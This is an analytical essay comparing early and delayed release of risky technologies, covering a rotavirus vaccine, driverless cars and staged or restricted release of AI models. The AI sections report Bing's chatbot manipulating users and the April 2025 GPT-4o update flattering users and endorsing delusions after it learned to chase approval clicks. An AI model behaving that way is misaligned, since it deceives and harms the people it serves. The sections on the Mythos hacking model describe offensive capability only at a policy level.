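In the United States, the vaccine would have saved a few lives per million and spared many children a hospital stay, but it would also have given 100 healthy infants a dangerous obstruction. Hospitals there could treat the disease well, so waiting for a safer vaccine was defensible. In poor countries, the vaccine would have prevented at least 17 deaths for each one it caused, even if no infant with an obstruction got surgery.

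It is harder to say how many children died because of the withdrawal. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the world's infants each year until early 2006, it would have prevented about 143,000 deaths and caused at most 8,500. Even a tenth may be too optimistic, because RotaShield was expensive and nobody had yet shown how well it worked in the poorest countries of Africa and Asia. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend rotavirus vaccines for all countries until 2009, and most African countries introduced them only after 2011. If RotaShield had reached just 1% of infants, it would have prevented about 14,000 deaths.

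Health officials in poorer countries could have kept using RotaShield, but it would have been politically difficult to give children a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe. Another option was to give the first dose only to infants under three months old, which might have removed much of the risk. Some later analyses suggested that most of the obstructions occurred in infants who got their first dose after that age, though other researchers disputed this.

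WHO later faced a similar choice with the new vaccines. It had advised against starting them in older infants because of the risk of obstruction, but many children in poor countries came late for their vaccinations and so missed out. Researchers estimated in 2012 that dropping the age limits would prevent about 47,000 more rotavirus deaths among the children born in one year and cause about 300 deaths from obstruction. WHO dropped the limits soon afterwards.

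## What waiting for safer driverless cars costs in lives

Delaying driverless cars leaves people driving themselves, just as delaying a vaccine leaves children catching the disease it would prevent. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people were killed on American roads that year. The RAND model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimates how many road deaths a stricter safety requirement for driverless cars would add or prevent.

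### How the RAND model works

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares three release policies. The first lets people buy driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other two delay sales until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

For each policy, the model projects how much Americans will drive and how dangerous human driving will be. It then sets how quickly driverless cars take over those miles after release and how quickly they become safer. To get each year's deaths, it multiplies the miles driven by humans and by driverless cars by their respective death rates and adds the results. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list two further inputs: how much the new cars increase total driving, and whether cars already sold can receive later improvements.

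Nobody knew the right values, so Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different values and added up the deaths in each. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all the scenarios. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in every scenario, often over half a million more, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

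RAND describes two of the scenarios in detail. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, account for 80% of driving after 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, though RAND says this had no influence on the work. Readers can check the assumptions because RAND published the model and an online tool for changing them.

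### A version with round numbers

In its public explanation, RAND stresses that driverless cars improve faster when more people use them. But in its two scenarios, early release puts the cars on the road 20 years sooner and makes them nearly perfect only about five years sooner. A simplified model shows which effect matters more.

Suppose that human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year and that total driving stays constant. Once released, driverless cars take over another 2% of all miles each year. They start out 10% safer than people. In public use they gain 5 percentage points of safety a year, and in testing alone they gain 4, up to a limit of 90%. Then:

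lives saved in a year = 40,000 × driverless share of miles × safety advantage

Ten years after early release, for example, the cars drive 20% of miles and are 60% safer, so they save 4,800 lives that year.

The cars arrive after about 16 years under the 75% policy and after 20 under the 90% policy. By year 15, the 10% policy has saved 54,000 lives and the other two none. By year 50, the 10% policy has saved 873,000 lives, the 75% policy 410,000 and the 90% policy 324,000. The largest gap, between the 10% and 90% policies, is again a little over half a million lives.

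The next table changes the assumptions and counts the lives saved by year 30:

| Assumptions | Release at 10% safer | Release at 75% safer | Release at 90% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 297,000 | 68,000 | 36,000 |
| Cars improve only through testing, by 4 points a year | 281,000 | 68,000 | 36,000 |
| A disaster after early release halves the growth in uptake for five years | 256,000 | 68,000 | 36,000 |
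| Testing alone adds 16 points a year | 321,000 | 242,000 | 225,000 |
| The same, and cars released later spread a third faster | 321,000 | 323,000 | 300,000 |

Learning from use matters little, since early release saves only 16,000 fewer lives without it. Most of the advantage comes from people adopting the cars sooner, because cars that go on sale 20 years later are still rare in year 30. The two policies save about the same number of lives only if testing makes the cars safe within a few years and buyers then adopt them faster. RAND also found that waiting could at best roughly match early release, if cars improved rapidly without wide use, but said those conditions "seem implausible".

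All 500 scenarios also start with cars that are safer than the average driver, so waiting can save more lives only by making later cars safer or more popular.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers releasing driverless cars before they are as safe as human drivers. In its simplified model, cars that start out 10% more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 50 extra deaths in their first two years, because few people would have one. By year 30, releasing them early would have saved 73,000 more lives than waiting five years for them to become 10% safer. This result depends on people buying the cars just as eagerly while they are more dangerous than human drivers, which is hard to believe.

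### Risk from machines, and who bears it

Groves acknowledged that society may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from people. The model counts a death caused by software the same as one caused by a drunk driver, so it can't be used to judge whether people are wrong to see a difference. It can show what happens if people act on that view. A user can enter slower uptake, but the model does not predict how the public would react to a crash.

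Even if a disaster caused a backlash that halved the growth in uptake for five years, early release would still save more lives than the strictest policies. A backlash would have to keep the cars off the road for roughly 20 years to make early release worse than a 20-year wait. The risk of a backlash matters much more when the alternative is a short wait. In the simplified model, waiting two years for cars that are 18% safer saves 262,000 lives by year 30, slightly more than the 256,000 saved by early release followed by the five-year backlash. Early release without a backlash saves many more than either. The two-year wait is therefore worthwhile only if it would prevent the backlash and the chance of one would otherwise be above about 85%.

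Kalra's preference for a compromise between the two extremes is a reasonable judgment about public opinion, but it doesn't follow from the 500 scenarios. In all of them, the earliest release saved the most lives over the long term.

Early release can also harm some people even if it reduces deaths overall. Suppose the first buyers are careful people whose own driving causes half as many deaths per mile as the average driver's. A car that is 10% safer than average would be 80% more dangerous than their own driving. In the simplified model, their switch would cause about 3,400 extra deaths over the first eight years, until the car became 50% safer than average. By year 30, early release would still have led to fewer total deaths than waiting, but the people who died in those eight years would not have benefited.

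Evidence since 2017 suggests that driverless cars don't protect their passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Waymo reports that its cars have had 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injure cyclists.

More driving could cancel some of the benefit. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect privately owned driverless cars to increase total driving, even though their owners would no longer drive around looking for convenient parking. If cars are 10% safer per mile, 11% more driving wipes out the gain, but if they are 90% safer, people would have to drive ten times as much to wipe it out. RAND's model allows for extra driving, but according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, it does not account for hacking, which could make many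 cars dangerous at once.

### The record to 2026

Uptake has been far slower than in RAND's early-release scenario. Waymo's cars had driven just over 220 million rider-only miles by March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by June. They drove about 51 million miles in those three months, or roughly one in 16,000 of the more than 800 billion miles Americans drive in that time. In the simplified model, cars released in 2020 would be driving about one mile in eight by 2026.

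Waymo's cars became safe after less use than RAND expected. They made most of their progress before wide deployment, and already had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million rider-only miles. By that point, however, 14 years had passed since Google started the project.

If injury crashes are a fair guide to deaths, Waymo's cars now meet RAND's 75% standard on the city streets where they operate. Whether the threshold is 10% or 75% would then make little difference for Waymo, and the number of lives saved would depend mainly on how fast its service grows. In May 2026, the doctors Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol organized an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, that urges governments to clear the way for driverless cars (Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026)). The letter cites Waymo's 85% reduction in crashes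 with serious injuries or deaths. Most of those crashes involve injuries but no deaths, so the figure is weaker evidence about deaths than it sounds.

The Toronto surgeons Armaan Malhotra, Avery Nathens and colleagues used real crash data for a forecast in JAMA Surgery. They assumed that driverless cars reduce injuries by 80%, based on Waymo's results, or by a more cautious 50%. If the cars drive 1% of American miles and reduce injuries by 50%, they would prevent about 67,000 injuries over a decade. If they reach 10% of miles by 2035 and reduce injuries by 80%, they would prevent more than a million (Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*).

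In *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, Malhotra told Howe that the results were surprisingly sensitive to the rate of adoption and reaching the higher figure would take a "monumental effort". Waymo's current mileage would have to grow about 1,600-fold. The forecast updates RAND's assumption about safety, but it does not compare release policies or estimate deaths. If the 80% reduction also applied to deaths, driverless cars covering 10% of American miles would save about 2,900 lives a year at the 2025 death toll. Each year of delay in reaching that share would mean about 2,900 more deaths.

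### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

The U.S. traffic death rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about three deaths. Even if there had been none, the 3/n rule, which gives a 95% confidence bound, would only rule out a death rate above 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate.

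Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that proving a car's safety could take anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The answer depends mostly on how much safer the car really is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate distance is:

miles needed ≈ 1.96 / [human death rate × (1 − √(1 − reduction))²]

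Here the reduction is the true fall in deaths per mile, written as a fraction. With the 2025 death rate, the formula gives:

| True reduction in deaths | Deaths expected with human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.6 billion |
| 50% | 23 | 2.1 billion |
| 20% | 176 | 16 billion |
| 10% | 745 | 68 billion |

The formula slightly underestimates the miles needed when deaths are so few, and an exact calculation for the first row gives about 660 million miles. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would reach that distance in the first half of 2028, but it would need until about 2035 to demonstrate a 50% reduction. These figures assume that the national death rate applies to the streets where Waymo drives. If human drivers there kill half as many people per mile, every distance doubles. The benchmark is also changing, since the national rate fell to 1.02 in the first half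 of 2026 (Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*).

Other estimates of how much driving is needed differ because they are based on different kinds of proof. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists three: RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, Volvo's of 5 billion to show 50%, and 30 billion to show 99.9% from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It says all three used statistics that are inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

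*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) requires about 844 million failure-free miles, including a safety factor of two, to show a death rate half that of human drivers. That test is too strict to be useful. Cars exactly twice as safe as human drivers would be expected to have six deaths over that distance, so they would almost certainly fail. Even cars 80% safer than human drivers would pass only about one time in 11.

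Mileage is only one source of evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, argues that analysts should ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had before release. It also warns that companies still make strong safety claims on far too little evidence.

A regulator would have particular trouble applying RAND's 10% policy. Kalra told Transport Topics that "no one yet knows" how to demonstrate that a car has reached a given level of safety. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take Waymo more than 300 years at its 2026 pace. Injury crashes are far more common, so about 200 million miles would be enough in principle to demonstrate a 10% reduction in those, but errors in the human benchmark could easily be as large as the 10% difference. An 80% reduction in injuries is large enough to detect despite such errors, so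 a stricter threshold would be easier to enforce, even though more people die under it in RAND's model.

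## What staged release of AI models achieved from 2019 to 2025

Researchers can compare Waymo's crashes with the miles its cars drive. AI developers publish no equivalent figure for language models, so the evidence on staged release comes from a few cases, starting with GPT-2 in 2019.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, so it can continue almost any text. It is weak by today's standards, but no earlier model could write such coherent passages. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse.

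*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how OpenAI reached this decision. A senior employee recalled wondering whether the lab had built "deep fakes for text", and said people had warned against releasing it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to set an example, because they expected AI to become more dangerous and thought researchers used to publishing everything would find it hard to change later. In January 2019 they read a Google blog post that mentioned generating "realistic, long articles", and decided to act before someone else released a similar model.

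The staged release was therefore partly a rehearsal, which could be useful even if GPT-2 was harmless. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for publishing the model and pointed out that even OpenAI was not confident about the danger. OpenAI did not call its approach "staged release" until May.

| 2019 | OpenAI's releases (model size in parameters) | Other groups |
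|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million, plus sample texts from all four versions | The makers of a similar model, Grover, publish their code but hold back their largest versions |
| June | | A German student announces a copy of the largest GPT-2, then decides not to publish it |
| August | 774 million | Two Brown University graduates publish their own copy of the largest GPT-2 |
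| September | | Salesforce publishes a slightly larger model; Grover's makers publish their largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

#### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Two researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Cornell later compared three sizes of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small gain between the two larger versions made OpenAI more comfortable publishing the largest.

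Other partners studied GPT-2's biases, how to detect its output, and how extremists might misuse it. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism center showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the largest version, but OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose that 1 in 100 articles is machine-written and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but flag 495 human-written ones, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds, it would catch nearly all the machine-written articles and flag only about ten human-written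 ones.

These results are useful, but it is unclear how much they affected the release. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or signs of misuse could still change its plan. By November, other groups had published similar models, and OpenAI said it was continuing its staged release partly to give the AI community a complete example of the process. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that these models had contributed to the final decision.

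#### How long the delay really lasted

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took about two months to build Grover, a model designed to write fake news, to study how to detect it. They gave the largest version to other researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching for each person's name on Google.

Connor Leahy, the German student, spent about 200 hours on his copy, using computing worth about $43,000 that Google had given him. He planned to publish it until a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, changed his mind. The researcher argued that although releasing this model would do little harm, AI labs should be free to take their time without pressure from others. Leahy's copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

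The Brown graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their model. On standard tests it generally scored slightly below OpenAI's largest version and above the second largest. They also used free computing from Google, which wanted to show off its chips. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done the same for under $10,000.

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" because a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. So for at least the last two months of the nine-month release, OpenAI's restraint did not keep such a model from anyone. Several companies also held back their own large models, though not always for fear of misuse. NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, and the Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI out of respect while disagreeing about the danger.

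#### Did withholding the model slow work on defenses?

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. He said language models were the best available tools for recognizing text that the same models had written. OpenAI's tests partly support him, since detectors became more accurate when trained on text from larger models. Grover's developers had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered them only limited access, so they built their own model. Cohen and Gokaslan had also failed to get access before they made their copy of GPT-2.

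Still, the harm to defensive research was probably modest. From May, anyone could train a detector on the sample texts from all four versions, and Grover's makers lost only about two months. Detectors also protect people only if websites use them, and publishing a detector helps propagandists learn to evade it. But OpenAI could have given more researchers controlled access, which might have produced better defenses and removed one motive for copying the model.

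#### Three explanations for the lack of misuse

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have worked, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the copies may have made the delay pointless.

OpenAI's evidence came mainly from monitoring public websites and forums. Solaiman and colleagues found some people discussing misuse, but these people had little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought media coverage of the announcement had prompted it. They also warned that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

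If monitors notice each case of misuse with probability q and see none, there could still have been up to about 3/q cases, by a version of the 3/n rule. For example, if they notice one case in 20, there could have been up to about 60. Nobody knows the real value of q.

The best evidence that OpenAI overestimated GPT-2's danger is that widespread misuse did not soon follow once anyone could download the model. Clark (2024), OpenAI's former policy director, writes in *Import AI 375* that every misuse OpenAI predicted did happen, but mostly much later and with far better models. Misuse also spread only once AI tools became very easy to use. Clark now suspects that withholding GPT-2 led people to make more copies of it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

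Supporters of the delay can reply that it gave people time to prepare, which was one of OpenAI's aims, but nobody measured whether the public became more skeptical of what it read. The copy from Brown ended the effective delay after about six months, though that doesn't make those six months pointless. If Clark is right, the delay also caused some of the copying.

All three explanations predict little visible misuse in 2019. Choosing between them would require a comparison, for example between GPT-2 and a similar model published in full on the first day, with equally good monitoring of both. No such comparison was available, and nobody could observe most of GPT-2's users.

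OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the lab treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the release, objected that the company had released the model step by step and shared lessons each time (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down. Nobody could have provided overwhelming evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, or that it was safe.

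### GPT-4 and Bing

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and from June 2020 gave developers access through its own servers, so it could monitor their use and cut them off if necessary. OpenAI later said that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experience is consistent with Gans's argument that people learn about some harms only through use.

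GPT-4 looks like a better test of whether waiting helps, because two companies released closely related versions at different times. OpenAI tested the model for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft used an early version in the chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot reached its first users that February.

Bing's chatbot sometimes insisted that false information was correct or tried to persuade users to leave their spouses, according to Fortune (2023). GeekWire reported that it also argued with users and that Microsoft then curbed this tendency.

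The comparison with Bing does not show that the longer wait made GPT-4 safer. Microsoft's first users got the model only about five weeks before OpenAI's release, so most of the six months had already passed. Microsoft has not made clear how much of OpenAI's safety work its early version included. It also connected the model to a search engine and added its own instructions, so the same model could have behaved differently in the two products even if both companies had released it on the same day. Microsoft also staged Bing's release, with a limited preview before opening it to everyone.

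OpenAI's published measurements don't isolate the benefit of waiting either. Its best-known figure is that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the previous model, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure combines the effects of six months of safety work and a more capable model. To measure the effect of the wait, OpenAI would have needed to run the same tests on GPT-4 at the start and end of the six months.

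OpenAI published some answers from early and final versions of GPT-4 side by side, in which the final version refused dangerous requests that the early one had answered. OpenAI made these improvements during the waiting period. But it chose the examples itself, so they can't show how often the model improved. They also involve people asking for dangerous help, whereas the problem with Bing's chatbot was that it mistreated ordinary users.

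### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025).

OpenAI reacted quickly. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

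Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, asked expert testers to try the model and gave it to a small number of ordinary users. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The trial with users was a staged rollout, and it failed because engineers measured signs of approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which a flattering model is likely to get more of. The update's training had also used thumbs-up clicks as a reward, so the trial partly tested whether the model had learned to please people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this kind of flattery as exploiting quirks in human evaluators instead of giving them better answers. The same trial would probably have produced equally encouraging results with ten times as many users or another month.

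Unlike a rare drug side effect, the flattery was common enough for users to notice within days, but OpenAI had no test for it. It has since added one and promised to block releases over bad behavior even when user trials look good. It also planned an early-testing phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI did not say how many of them used the faulty update. If half of them opened ChatGPT while the update was live, up to 250 million people used it. OpenAI could have limited this to 5 million by first releasing the update to 1% of users and testing it for flattery. The number of people harmed is also unknown. A model that encourages someone's delusion could do serious damage in a single conversation, or none if the person doesn't take it seriously.

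The reversal was possible because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could not have taken GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. In Gans's model, using a technology early is much more attractive when people can stop. That favors trying out an AI model on a company's servers before publishing its weights, but only if the company can keep the weights secret.

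### Why incident databases don't give an accident rate

Researchers can't check whether more testing of OpenAI's models led to less harm, because there are no accident rates to compare across releases. OpenAI staff had only nine days to test the safety of the original GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024), compared with about six months for GPT-4. But nobody knows whether GPT-4o harmed more people per conversation than GPT-4 did.

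Researchers can't answer that question from public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which rely mostly on news reports and so contain the harms that journalists notice and find interesting. Dozens of articles may cover a chatbot's strange declaration of love, but a fraud may go unrecorded because the victim never learns that a language model wrote the email.

The databases also have no good measure of exposure. For chatbots, researchers would need the number of conversations with each version of each model, ideally separated by use, since asking for a recipe carries less risk than asking for medical advice. A count of weekly users is a poor substitute, because one person may ask a single question and another may talk for hours every night. Even the developer doesn't know how much people use a model they can download, like GPT-2.

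Incident counts also depend on how a database defines an incident. A database might record the GPT-4o update as one incident, or as a separate one for each person harmed. If each fault counts as one incident, a fault that reaches a thousand testers counts the same as one that reaches hundreds of millions of people. The count then doesn't reflect the main benefit of a staged rollout, which is that faults reach fewer people.

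Even a perfectly measured accident rate for chatbots would need something to compare it with. People who get bad medical advice from ChatGPT might otherwise have found equally bad advice through a search engine, or they might have seen a doctor.

### Small steps and large steps

Skeptics argue that most new models improve so little on existing ones that staging their release achieves almost nothing. A spammer can use last month's model while waiting for the new one. One researcher mocked OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, pointing out that the model beat the previous best by only 0.8 points on a standard language test. Judging by the Cornell results, this objection was fair by the last stage, which added just 0.19 points of credibility on a ten-point scale. If a developer already tests its models well and monitors their use, a slow release may add little protection.

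The GPT-4o update shows a limit to this argument. OpenAI considered it fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, yet it changed how the model responded to people in distress. A small gain in ability can come with a large change in behavior, and a staged rollout is meant to stop that kind of mistake early.

Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that learning from successive releases works best when they are frequent and the changes are minor. He said some of OpenAI's new systems could differ too much from earlier ones for this to work well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, says gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has fixed them.

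The choice of stages therefore matters. Releasing smaller versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, reveals little about abilities that only the larger versions have. Giving the finished model to a small group first avoids this problem. That approach helps most when a model is far more capable than its predecessors, which was the case when some companies withheld models in 2026.

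## What withheld and restricted AI models achieved in 2026

In a restricted release, a company gives an AI model only to chosen users, while others wait or never get it. The best-known example from 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find security flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before criminals had a similar model.

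### Who got Mythos Preview, and for how long

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. About 50 organizations had access at first. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October, the company merged Glasswing with a program for security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

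Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners but released a later model in two versions. Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted organizations. Fable 5.1, open to anyone since September 1, is the same model with safeguards that decline risky security requests or pass them to other Claude models, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public therefore waited at most five months for comparable ability from Anthropic. The company used some of that time to build the safeguards. In June, it had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them yet.

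A rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability on record that April, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). By August, four publicly released models had broken through a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to breach, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face, so Glasswing mainly kept criminals from having this ability without safeguards.

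### Did defenders fix the flaws first?

Glasswing prevents an attack only if a partner finds a flaw that an attacker would have used, programmers fix it, and users install the fix in time. As Lee (2026) explains in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a published fix does not protect users who have not received it. Fixing a flaw also prevents no attack if no attacker would have found it or if someone else would have fixed it anyway.

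Nobody can observe all of this, so the public figures cover only the early steps. The table shows Anthropic's counts on November 2, as reported by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
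| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those reviewers | 6,009 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| – reported, but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

By this count, maintainers (the programmers in charge of the software) had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, calls the result "a staggering failure" in its review *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 15 of the 217 fixes had appeared since early September, while the number of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000.

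The ledger almost certainly undercounts the fixes. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that it covers open-source software and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

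Anthropic also updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the 15 fixes in two months are a poor guide to the real pace. By the end of November, it had confirmed fixes for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. That is much better than 4%, but it leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws that Anthropic could not confirm as fixed.

People could not check possible flaws as fast as AI models found them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. The company began sending unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no security flaw and six described real but minor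 ones. The other nine were still undecided.

VulnCheck thinks such results cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. But that percentage covers only findings that outside reviewers had checked, so it is weak evidence of how many unchecked findings are real. VulnCheck also counts the many duplicates against that claim, although a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first.

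The duplicates are more useful as evidence of how quickly others were catching up. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted two in September and more than 1,600 in November. Some may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans flagged twice. But where outsiders found the same flaw, other people's tools could already detect it, which made fixing it urgent. Somebody might also have fixed it without Glasswing.

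#### The share of flaws that attackers use

VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them, or 0.45%. Attackers have used about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, according to the French site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, they would have used about six of the 442. A count of two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the difference may be real.

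The low share is hard to interpret, though. VulnCheck reads it as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also produce a low share, because attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the fix. Many of the 442 flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

Attackers may be using more flaws even though the share of all flaws they use has stayed stable. Clubic reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. If attackers still use 1.4% of them, the number they use has more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. Neither the share nor the count measures harm, since one flaw can lead to a single break-in or to thousands.

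A better test would compare organizations that joined Glasswing in April with similar ones that joined in June. If early access prevented attacks, the April group should have had fewer break-ins per organization later in the year. Anthropic chose both groups, so this would not be a clean natural experiment, but it would measure protection better than a count of repairs does.

#### Defenders who were left out

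A restricted release also keeps the model from most defenders, and any attack that succeeds because a defender had to use a weaker tool is displaced harm. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the AI company Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because American models declined to help.

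The software developer Simon Willison thought on launch day that the restriction was worth these costs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), he accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare and expected similar abilities to spread before long.

### How long the head start lasted

The head start ended when people could download a comparable model and run it without monitoring. The Chinese company Z.ai announced such a model, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later, about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach that level within six to 12 months, but the first downloadable model at that level came out less than three months later.

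Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report Anthropic's tests of the Chinese model. It built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. A gap of six could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that freely available rivals are dangerous, but other testers also find short lags:

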